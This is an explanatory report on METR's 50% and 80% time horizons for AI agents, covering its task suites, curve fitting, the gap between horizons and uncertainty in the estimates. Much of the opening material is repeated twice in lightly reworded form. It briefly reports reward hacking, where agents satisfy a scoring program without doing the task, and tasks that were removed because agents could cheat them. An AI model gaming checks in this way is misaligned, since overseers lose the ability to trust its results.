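# Task length and reliability: what 50% and 80% time horizons say about using AI agents for production work

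## What does a 50% time horizon measure?

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer and reading the results. Task length is measured in human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the task, or how long researchers estimate they would take. An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50%. If that horizon is two hours, the agent should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

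METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues. A revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, appeared later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The researchers wanted a scale that would outlast any single benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to compare models, and it stops being informative once models solve nearly all of them. Measuring tasks by how long they take people allowed METR to place GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than continue a text, on the same scale as the agents of 2025. On that scale, the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months.

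That trend made the measure well known. People now also use a single agent's horizon to judge how much work they could hand to it, and for that purpose the details of how METR produces the number matter a good deal.

### The tasks

METR estimates horizons on a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that every agent attempts. The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning and take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that all count as eight hours long. The remaining 66 were the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these because models as weak as GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail everything longer than a minute, so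 their horizons could not have been measured without shorter tasks.

One of the short tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run). One file is named "run.sh", and the other three have different endings. In one of the longest tasks, which takes eight hours, the agent receives a slow program for testing trades and has to rewrite parts of it for a graphics processor. The goal is to make the program 30 times faster while keeping all its functions. According to Kwa and colleagues, the shortest tasks that could be economically relevant projects on their own take about one hour. An example is writing a script that converts data from one format to another when the conversion rules have to be inferred from examples.

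In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could too easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others take. Even so, in a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as already nearly saturated.

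Almost all the tasks in the suite are software work of some kind. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, gave three reasons for this in an interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The dangers METR worries about most would arise through software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research; AI developers concentrate on the same fields; and a program can check the answers. Rein agreed that this choice makes agents look better than they are at other kinds of work.

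### From attempts to a curve

METR measures the human time for a task by having people do it. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and had them work in the same computer environment as the agents. For HCAST, it also paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. METR's own staff timed the SWAA steps. The original paper drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. Rein told Filan that METR wanted people who would do such a task in their jobs, since the time taken by a randomly chosen person would mean little.

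People differ a lot in speed, so METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, because one very slow person raises it less than they would raise the ordinary average. For two attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR excludes failed attempts. Some people failed because they gave up early to move on to a better-paid task, which has no bearing on how hard the first one was. But others presumably failed because the task was hard, so Kwa and colleagues expect the human times of the longer tasks to be somewhat too low.

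The agents then attempt every task several times, eight in the original paper and six under the current procedure, which METR describes on its page of latest figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each attempt, and METR turns the score into a pass or a fail. Where a task allows partial scores, METR sets the pass mark at roughly what a skilled person achieves, so an agent that gets most of the way there fails. When Kwa and colleagues counted partial scores instead, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, rose from about one hour to nearly two. They kept pass or fail because, on most tasks, an average score of one half is easier to reach than human-level work half the time. Humans review only attempts that look like reward hacking, where the agent has satisfied the scoring program without doing the task.

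The result is a success rate averaged over a pool of tasks and over repeated attempts at each. METR also weights the tasks, because some are near-copies of one another. Each task in a family of *n* similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so nine crossword puzzles together count as three tasks.

Last, METR plots success against the logarithm of human time, so every doubling of task length covers the same distance, whether from four minutes to eight or from four hours to eight. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that stays close to 100% for very short tasks, drops most steeply in the middle and flattens out near zero for very long ones. Two numbers determine each agent's curve. The first is the task length at which it crosses 50%, which is the 50% horizon. The second is the slope, which is how steeply predicted success falls as task length doubles.

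An agent's 50% horizon is a prediction from a curve fitted to all of the tasks, including those that take seconds. METR does not calculate it by counting passes among tasks of exactly the horizon length. The prediction's accuracy is limited by how well human time tracks difficulty for agents. That link is fairly strong. In the first version of the paper, human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in tasks' success rates averaged across models. Even so, tasks that take humans the same time can differ widely in how hard agents find them.

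METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, without any extra attempts by the agents. It is the human time at which predicted success is 80%, and because success falls with length, it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. In a note on the method's limitations, written by one of the paper's main authors, METR (2026) pointed out that because the whole curve has only one slope, an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. In another note, on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that the curve is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks and tends to come out too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

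### Why METR chose 50%

The 50% threshold comes partly from item response theory, a method for analysing educational and psychological tests. It defines a person's ability as the difficulty of question they have an even chance of getting right. The usual method infers difficulty from people's answers, but Kwa and colleagues at METR used the time humans take instead. On the resulting curve, 50% is the only threshold whose position does not depend on the slope. Any error in the slope affects the 80% horizon, and affects a 95% or 99% horizon more.

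Data are also scarcer at stricter thresholds. Measuring a 99% horizon well requires many tasks that an agent passes about 99% of the time. METR estimated that this would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than all of version 1.1 contains. Nearly all of them would have to be free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on.

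The threshold did not matter much for METR's original purpose. The paper was about the rate of growth, and it included 80% horizons to check whether a different threshold would change that rate. The rate barely changed, with a doubling time of 213 days at 80% and 212 at 50% in the first version. The limitations note calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

These are good reasons to track progress with the 50% horizon, but they have no bearing on whether an agent that fails half the time is useful at work, and METR does not claim that they do. The same note says that some tasks, where reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify, would need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

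### Reading a horizon of five hours

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 289 minutes. On the version 1.1 suite, the estimate was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. A correction to METR's fitting procedure in March 2026 affected the measurements again, so the horizon is best given as about five hours. There are stronger models now, but their horizons are harder to measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

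The five hours are how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, mainly because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go. An agent could finish a five-hour task in an hour, or keep working until it hit METR's limit and fail, and neither running time would be used to calculate its horizon. So readers can't infer from the figure how long they can leave the agent unattended.

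Agents complete some tasks well beyond their 50% time horizon and fail others well short of it, so the horizon is not a limit below which every task is safe. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent may therefore be almost certain to pass a particular two-hour task, or almost certain to fail it, and the horizon alone is not enough to predict which. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a short guide to the data, misleadingly describes the figure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", although it describes the method correctly further down the same page.

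METR also ran a few agents on real requests for changes to its own software. One request was to write simple comments across ten files, which took people who maintained the software less than five minutes. No agent completed it in about 30 attempts, even though the best of the models, OpenAI's o1, had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. An outside contractor took 93 minutes to do the same job, which would put it well past the agents' horizons. Whether the agents failed at a trivial task therefore depends on whose time is used to measure its length.

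METR times people who know their field but have never seen the project, and it compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. This is the main reason a five-hour horizon does not equal five hours of work by an employee who knows the project. On the requests that both groups attempted, contractors took between five and 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, five hours for an outsider would be between 17 minutes and an hour for someone who knows the code. A handful of requests in one repository is too little data for a reliable conversion rate, and METR's tasks need less background knowledge than these requests did, so the true gap is probably smaller. I still expect it to be large for most established projects.

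## What does a 50% time horizon measure?

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. An agent is an AI model plus the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer and reading the results. A task's length is its human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do it or how long researchers estimate it would take them. An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50%. If that horizon is two hours, the agent should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

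The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in March 2025, and a revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. METR wanted a scale that would outlast any single benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare models, and it stops being informative once models solve nearly all of them. By measuring tasks by how long they take people, METR could place GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than continue a text, on the same scale as the agents of 2025. On that scale, the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months.

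That trend made the measure well known. People now also cite a single agent's horizon to judge how much work they could give it, and for that use, the details of how METR measures the horizon matter a good deal.

### The tasks

METR estimates horizons on a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that every agent attempts. The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each counted as eight hours long. METR wrote the other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. It added them because models as weak as GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task longer than a minute, so their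 horizons could not be measured without shorter tasks.

In one of the short tasks, the agent has to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run) from four files, only one of which, "run.sh", has the right ending. This takes a person three seconds. One of the longest tasks takes a person eight hours. The agent has to rewrite parts of a slow program, which tests trades against past data, to run on a graphics processor, with the goal of making it 30 times faster without losing any of its functions. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically relevant projects take about an hour. One such task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after inferring the conversion rules from examples.

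In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could too easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By February 2026, agents had nearly saturated the enlarged suite, according to a progress report (METR, 2026).

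Almost all the tasks in the suite are software work. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, gave three reasons for this in an interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026). METR worries most about dangers that would involve software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research; AI developers concentrate on the same fields; and a program can check the answers. Rein agreed that this choice makes agents look better than they are at other kinds of work.

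### From attempts to a curve

METR measures the human time for a task by having people do it. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gave them the same computer environment as the agents, and paid bonuses for good results. METR's own staff timed the SWAA steps. The original paper drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. Rein told Filan that METR wanted people who would do such tasks in their jobs, since the time a random person took would mean little.

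People differ a lot in speed, so METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary average is. Attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR excludes failed attempts. Some people failed because they gave up early to move on to a better-paying task, which has no bearing on how hard the first one was. But others presumably failed because the task was hard, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that leaving out their attempts makes the human times of the longer tasks too low.

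The agents then attempt every task eight times in the original paper and six times under the current procedure, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its latest figures. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. Where a task allows partial scores, METR sets the pass mark at roughly what a skilled person achieves, so an agent that gets most of the way there fails. When Kwa and colleagues counted partial scores instead, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rose from about one hour to nearly two. They thought the higher figure was an overstatement, because on most tasks an average score of one half is easier to reach than human-level work half the time. People review only the attempts that look like reward hacking, where the agent has satisfied the scoring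 program without doing the task.

The result is a success rate averaged over a pool of tasks and over repeated attempts at each. METR also weights the tasks, because some closely resemble one another. Each task in a family of *n* similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so nine crossword puzzles together count as three tasks.

In the last step, METR plots success against the logarithm of human time and fits a logistic curve to the points. On this scale every doubling of task length is an equal step, so the distance from four minutes to eight is the same as from four hours to eight. The curve is S-shaped. It stays close to 100% for very short tasks, drops most steeply in the middle and flattens out near zero for very long ones. Two numbers determine each agent's curve. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the slope is how steeply predicted success falls as task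 length doubles.

All of the tasks, including those that take seconds, influence where the curve crosses 50%. An agent's 50% horizon is therefore a prediction from the whole curve, and METR does not get it by counting passes among tasks of exactly that length. Its accuracy is limited by how well human time tracks difficulty for agents. The link is fairly strong, since human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rates averaged across models in the first version of the paper. But tasks that take humans equally long can still differ widely in difficulty for agents.

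METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, without any extra attempts by agents. It is the task length, in human time, at which predicted success is 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon because predicted success falls with length. In a note by one of the paper's main authors on the method's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that because the whole curve has a single slope, an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on very hard tasks. In another note, on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that the curve is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks and tends to come out shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

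### Why METR chose 50%

The 50% threshold comes partly from item response theory, a method for analysing educational and psychological tests. It measures a person's ability as the question difficulty at which they have an even chance of answering correctly. The usual method infers difficulty from people's answers, but Kwa and colleagues at METR used the time humans take instead. On the resulting curve, 50% is the only threshold that METR can read off without using the slope. Any error in the slope carries over into the 80% horizon, and more so into a 95% or 99% horizon.

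Data are also scarcer at stricter thresholds. Measuring a 99% horizon well requires many tasks that an agent passes about 99% of the time. METR estimated that this would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than all of version 1.1 contains. Nearly all of them would have to be free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98% and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on.

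The threshold did not matter much for METR's original purpose, which was to measure the rate of growth in time horizons. METR included 80% horizons to check whether a different threshold would change that rate, and it barely did. In the first version of the paper, the doubling time was 213 days at 80% and 212 days at 50%. The limitations note's author called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

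These are good reasons to track progress with the 50% horizon, but they don't show whether an agent that fails half the time is useful at work, and METR does not claim that they do. The same note says that automating some tasks, where reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify, would be worthwhile only at a success rate of 98% or more.

### Reading a horizon of five hours

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has an estimated 50% horizon of about five hours. METR first estimated it at 289 minutes, then at 320 minutes on the version 1.1 suite, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. METR's correction to its fitting procedure in March 2026 affected the measurements again, so a more exact figure isn't justified. There are stronger models now, but their horizons are harder to measure. When METR added Claude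 Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

The five hours are a person's working time. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go. An agent could finish a five-hour task in an hour, or keep working until it hit METR's limit and fail, and neither running time would affect its horizon. So the figure doesn't show how long someone can leave the agent unattended.

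Agents complete some tasks well beyond their 50% horizon and fail others well short of it, so the horizon is not a ceiling with everything below it safe. One line in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a short guide to the data, reads as if it were, saying that the figure depends on "the longest task that the model can complete", although the same page later describes the method correctly. METR gives the example of an agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 and has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome of giving such an agent a two-hour task may therefore be close to certain rather than 50-50, but nobody can predict from the horizon alone whether the agent will pass or fail.

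METR also ran a few agents on real requests for changes to its own software. One request was to write simple comments across ten files, which took the software's maintainers about five minutes. No agent completed it in about 30 attempts, even though the best of the models, OpenAI's o1, had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. An outside contractor took 93 minutes, so the task was trivial if measured by the maintainers' time but well past the agents' horizon if measured by the contractor's.

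METR bases its human times on people who know their field but have never seen the project, and compares them to new hires or freelancers. This is a large part of why a five-hour horizon does not translate into five hours of an employee's day. On the requests that both groups attempted, contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes an outsider five hours would take someone who knows the code between 17 minutes and an hour. A handful of requests in one repository is weak evidence for a general conversion rate, and the tasks in METR's suite need less background knowledge than these did, so the gap there is probably smaller.

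A 50% horizon of five hours also doesn't mean that an agent can do half of somebody's job. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR's tasks have neither. Very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake. Outside software, the horizon can be far shorter, and METR reports figures 40 to 100 times lower for work in which the agent has to operate a computer by sight. METR also doesn't add up hours across separate tasks, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent with a five-hour horizon might solve many weeks' worth of such problems and still fail at one complicated debugging task that takes a person two days. Doubling the horizon would not halve the work left for people, because even if the agent needs half as many interventions, its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to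 fix.

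## How much shorter are the tasks at 80% success and above?

METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, almost eleven times shorter. For most earlier agents, the 80% horizon was about five times shorter. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so a short formula can convert one to the other and calculate the horizons the curve implies at 90% or 99%.

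### From one horizon to another

Write *h* for an agent's 50% horizon, β for its slope and *t* for the human time of a task. The logistic curve then gives a predicted success rate of

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%, whatever the slope β. The term (t/h)^β is the odds of failure, the number of failures the curve predicts for each success. Doubling the task length multiplies those odds by 2^β, so they double with a slope of 1 and grow by about 40% with a slope of 0.5.

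To find the horizon at some other success rate *p*, set S(t) equal to *p* and solve for *t*. At a success rate of *p* the odds of failure are (1 − p)/p, so (t/h)^β must equal (1 − p)/p, and

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At 80% success, there is one failure for every four successes, so the odds of failure are 1/4 and the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). The horizon ratio, which is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon, is therefore 4^(1/β) and depends only on the slope β. A slope of 1 gives a ratio of 4, and a slope of 0.5 gives a ratio of 16.

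For Opus 4.5, the ratio is 289/27, or about 10.7. Solving 4^(1/β) = 10.7 gives a slope of about 0.58, and with that slope the formula yields a horizon at any threshold:

| Success rate | Predicted horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Times shorter than the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| 90% | about 7 minutes | 43 |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | 150 |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | 2,600 |

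METR published only the first two rows. The others are extrapolations, and they become less trustworthy further down the table. At 99%, the formula gives about seven seconds, which is too short for any job someone would give an agent. At 99.9%, it gives about an eighth of a second, which is shorter than any task. A curve of a different shape could pass close to the same two published points and still give quite different values at 95% and 99%.

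If the extrapolated curve is roughly right, task length falls quickly as the required success rate rises. For this agent, going from 80% to 90% success halves the failure rate and cuts the task length by a factor of four. Going from 90% to 95% halves the failure rate again and cuts the task length by nearly another factor of four.

### The published pairs

METR has published 50% and 80% horizons for many agents, but not all under the same conditions. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the original suite. METR also found that its March 2026 fitting correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. The table below shows which suite each pair of horizons comes from and whether METR published the pair before or after the correction.

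| Model | Suite | March 2026 correction | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the original paper | Original | Before | – | – | about 5 |
| o3 | Original | Before | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | Original | Before | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original | Before | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | Before | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
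| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | Before | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.1 | After | at least 16 h | about 3 h | at least 5 |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's pairs of figures for the OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5. The ratio stayed close to five up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, so dividing a 50% horizon by five gave a reasonable estimate of the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that rule would have given 58 minutes, more than twice the published 80% horizon.

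Some of the later jump may come from the fitting mistake. If the correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by the full 20% and left its 80% horizon unchanged, the two horizons would be 11.6 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of 11. That is still about twice the ratio for the OpenAI models.

The Mythos Preview row is the least certain. METR tested an early version of the model in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. For the 80% horizon, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives three hours and six minutes, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four hours. The lower figure is more likely to be METR's own estimate because it is exact to the minute, as METR's estimates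 usually are, whereas Naam uses a round number to describe a chart that runs from a few seconds to several hours. But Blockchain.News is a second-hand source, so the evidence supports only "about three hours".

Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of three hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, so the ratio between them is at least five. The ratio may have returned to the older pattern, or it may be as large as that of Opus 4.6 if the true 50% horizon is far beyond 16 hours. The suite has too few long tasks to tell. It measures the 80% horizon better, because three hours is well inside the range it covers. At 80%, Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 by a factor of about three, which is hard to see in the two 50% figures.

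### How a model can gain at 50% and barely move at 80%

The 50% horizon can also rise sharply while the 80% horizon barely changes. On METR's original suite, the 50% horizon more than doubled, from 137 minutes for GPT-5 to 289 for Opus 4.5, but the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27. Users who needed 80% reliability could therefore give Opus 4.5 tasks only two minutes longer than those they could give GPT-5.

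The slope accounts for the difference. Going from 50% to 80% success means cutting the odds of failure by a factor of four. The flatter the curve, the more slowly those odds fall as tasks get shorter, so the tasks have to be much shorter before the agent reaches 80%. In the formula, the 80% horizon is 2/β halvings below the 50% horizon. That was about two and a half halvings for GPT-5, with a slope of 0.81, and nearly three and a half for Opus 4.5. The extra halving cancelled almost all of Opus 4.5's gain at 50%. With GPT-5's slope, its 80% horizon would have been about 53 minutes.

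A flatter curve also gives a higher predicted success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon. For an eight-hour task, the predicted rate is 43% for Opus 4.5 and 26% for GPT-5. The curves cross at about 21 minutes. On shorter tasks, GPT-5 has the higher predicted success rate, even though its 50% horizon is less than half as long. Someone who used the 50% horizons to choose between the two for ten-minute tasks would therefore pick the model with the lower predicted success rate.

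Opus 4.5's results fitted the assumed logistic curve poorly, so its low 80% horizon doesn't show that it was worse at short tasks in general. It passed about a quarter of the tasks that take people between two and four hours, but about half of those that take between four and 16 hours. It also failed a few tasks of under a minute, all of which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed. A logistic curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so the best fit to unexpected failures on short tasks and unexpected successes on long ones is a curve that falls slowly, which has a low 80% horizon.

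The fitted curves imply that Opus 4.5 fails about one in 28 one-minute tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about one in 78. A few odd failures on very easy tasks can therefore shorten an 80% horizon by many minutes. The original suite also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, many of them cybersecurity problems, so a weakness in one subject could look like a general weakness at that length.

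A large horizon ratio may therefore mean that the agent is erratic and sometimes fails at tasks of any length, or that it is strong on some kinds of task and weak on others, with the weak kinds spread across all lengths. In the second case, users who know which kinds of task suit the agent can expect better results on those tasks than the 80% horizon suggests.

### A smaller gap when models' results set the difficulty

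METR starts from the time humans take to complete tasks. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) instead inferred each task's difficulty from which models passed it, then converted difficulty into human time. The model they ranked highest, Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about two hours. At 80% success, even the most recent models were mostly limited to tasks of less than an hour. This gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is much smaller than the one METR found for Opus 4.5.

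The method uses item response theory, the approach to test questions from which METR partly took its 50% threshold. Each model has an ability θ. Each task has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance that a model passes is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. Liu and colleagues estimated all of these quantities together from a large grid of passes and failures. The grid covered METR's original 170 tasks and four other collections: SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software projects), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), Cybench (security puzzles) and GDPval (professional tasks from 44 occupations). About half the grid was filled, since not every model had attempted every task. When they deleted half of the results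 and estimated again, the ranking of tasks by difficulty hardly changed.

To convert difficulty into hours, they compared it with METR's human times for the 170 tasks. The logarithm of human time rose almost linearly with difficulty, which accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. The conversion was fairly accurate on Cybench, where the predicted time was between half and double the fastest human team's time for 92% of the tasks.

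We can calculate the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons from these numbers. For an 80% chance of success, a(θ − b) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With a discrimination of 1, the task must be 1.39 units easier than one the model passes half the time. Each unit corresponds to a factor of 2.26 in task length, so the task must be about 3.1 times shorter, and a two-hour horizon at 50% becomes about 39 minutes at 80%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the factor is 9.6 and the 80% horizon is 12 to 13 minutes. Discrimination has the same role here as the slope in METR's formula, and Liu and colleagues found that it was clearly lower for MLE-bench and GDPval than for METR's tasks and SWE-bench. The gap should therefore be wider for the kinds of work in MLE-bench and GDPval, though an AI model judged the GDPval answers, and any errors it made would have flattened that curve further.

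BRIDGE finds a smaller gap than METR for much the same generation of models, probably in large part because its curve leaves out variation that METR's includes. METR's curve groups tasks by length, so two one-hour tasks count together even if one is harder for agents. Mixing easier and harder tasks at each length makes the curve flatter. BRIDGE sorts tasks by difficulty before drawing any curve, which removes this spread. It also counts a model as having passed one of METR's tasks if at least half of the model's attempts succeeded, which removes much of the variation between attempts.

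The two 80% figures therefore measure different things. BRIDGE's figure is the typical human time for tasks that are easy enough for models to have an 80% chance of success. METR's is the human time at which an agent should pass 80% of attempts, averaged over easy and hard tasks. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a job usually knows roughly how long it would take a person but not how difficult it would be for models, so METR's figure, with its larger gap, fits their situation better. BRIDGE is also not a fully independent check, because its time scale comes from METR's measurements.

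### A harder task set

METR built a new task set because its earlier suite lacked long tasks, which made Mythos Preview hard to place. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) introduced the new set, called TH2. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for the longest tasks are estimates.

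The same update included work that depends on judgment, where a longer horizon helped little. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an agent never produces an acceptable result on a kind of work, it has no 50% or 80% horizon for that work.

The figures are much higher on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from coverage in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives no success rate. If the week is a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, the formula gives very different 80% horizons depending on the missing slope. Forty hours at 50% would mean eight hours at 80% if the ratio between the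 two horizons is five, as it was for most models until late 2025, and just under three hours if the ratio is that of Opus 4.6.

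## How accurately is the 80% horizon known?

METR's corrected curve gives Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 model, an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Other reasonable analyses of the same results give values from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. The 50% horizon is also uncertain, but for partly different reasons.

### Which tasks determine each horizon

Tasks about as long as an agent's 50% horizon provide the most information about it, because the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails them. METR has few such tasks for the strongest agents. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of the suite take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. The data therefore barely limit how slowly the success curve can fall for long tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives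 METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5 to 66 hours.

METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, fitting a new curve each time and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or in the assumed shape of the curve.

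Changing the suite shows how much that luck matters. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the change raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered one GPT-4 version's from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Doubling the number of long tasks also narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The shortage of long tasks affects the 80% horizon less than the 50% horizon, but errors in the curve's slope affect it more, and the slope depends on results at every task length. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, would prefer a more flexible curve for estimating the 80% horizon, but METR has too few tasks to fit one with more than a couple of extra parameters.

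### What METR found when it changed the analysis

METR's March 2026 note described an error in its fitting procedure. METR had meant to choose the curve that made an agent's results most likely, but the procedure also penalised steep slopes (regularisation), which made all the curves slightly too shallow. This generally lowered 80% horizons, and it raised the 50% horizons of strong agents and lowered those of weak ones. Fixing the error lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 14.5 hours to 12 and raised its 80% horizon from 63 minutes to about 70.

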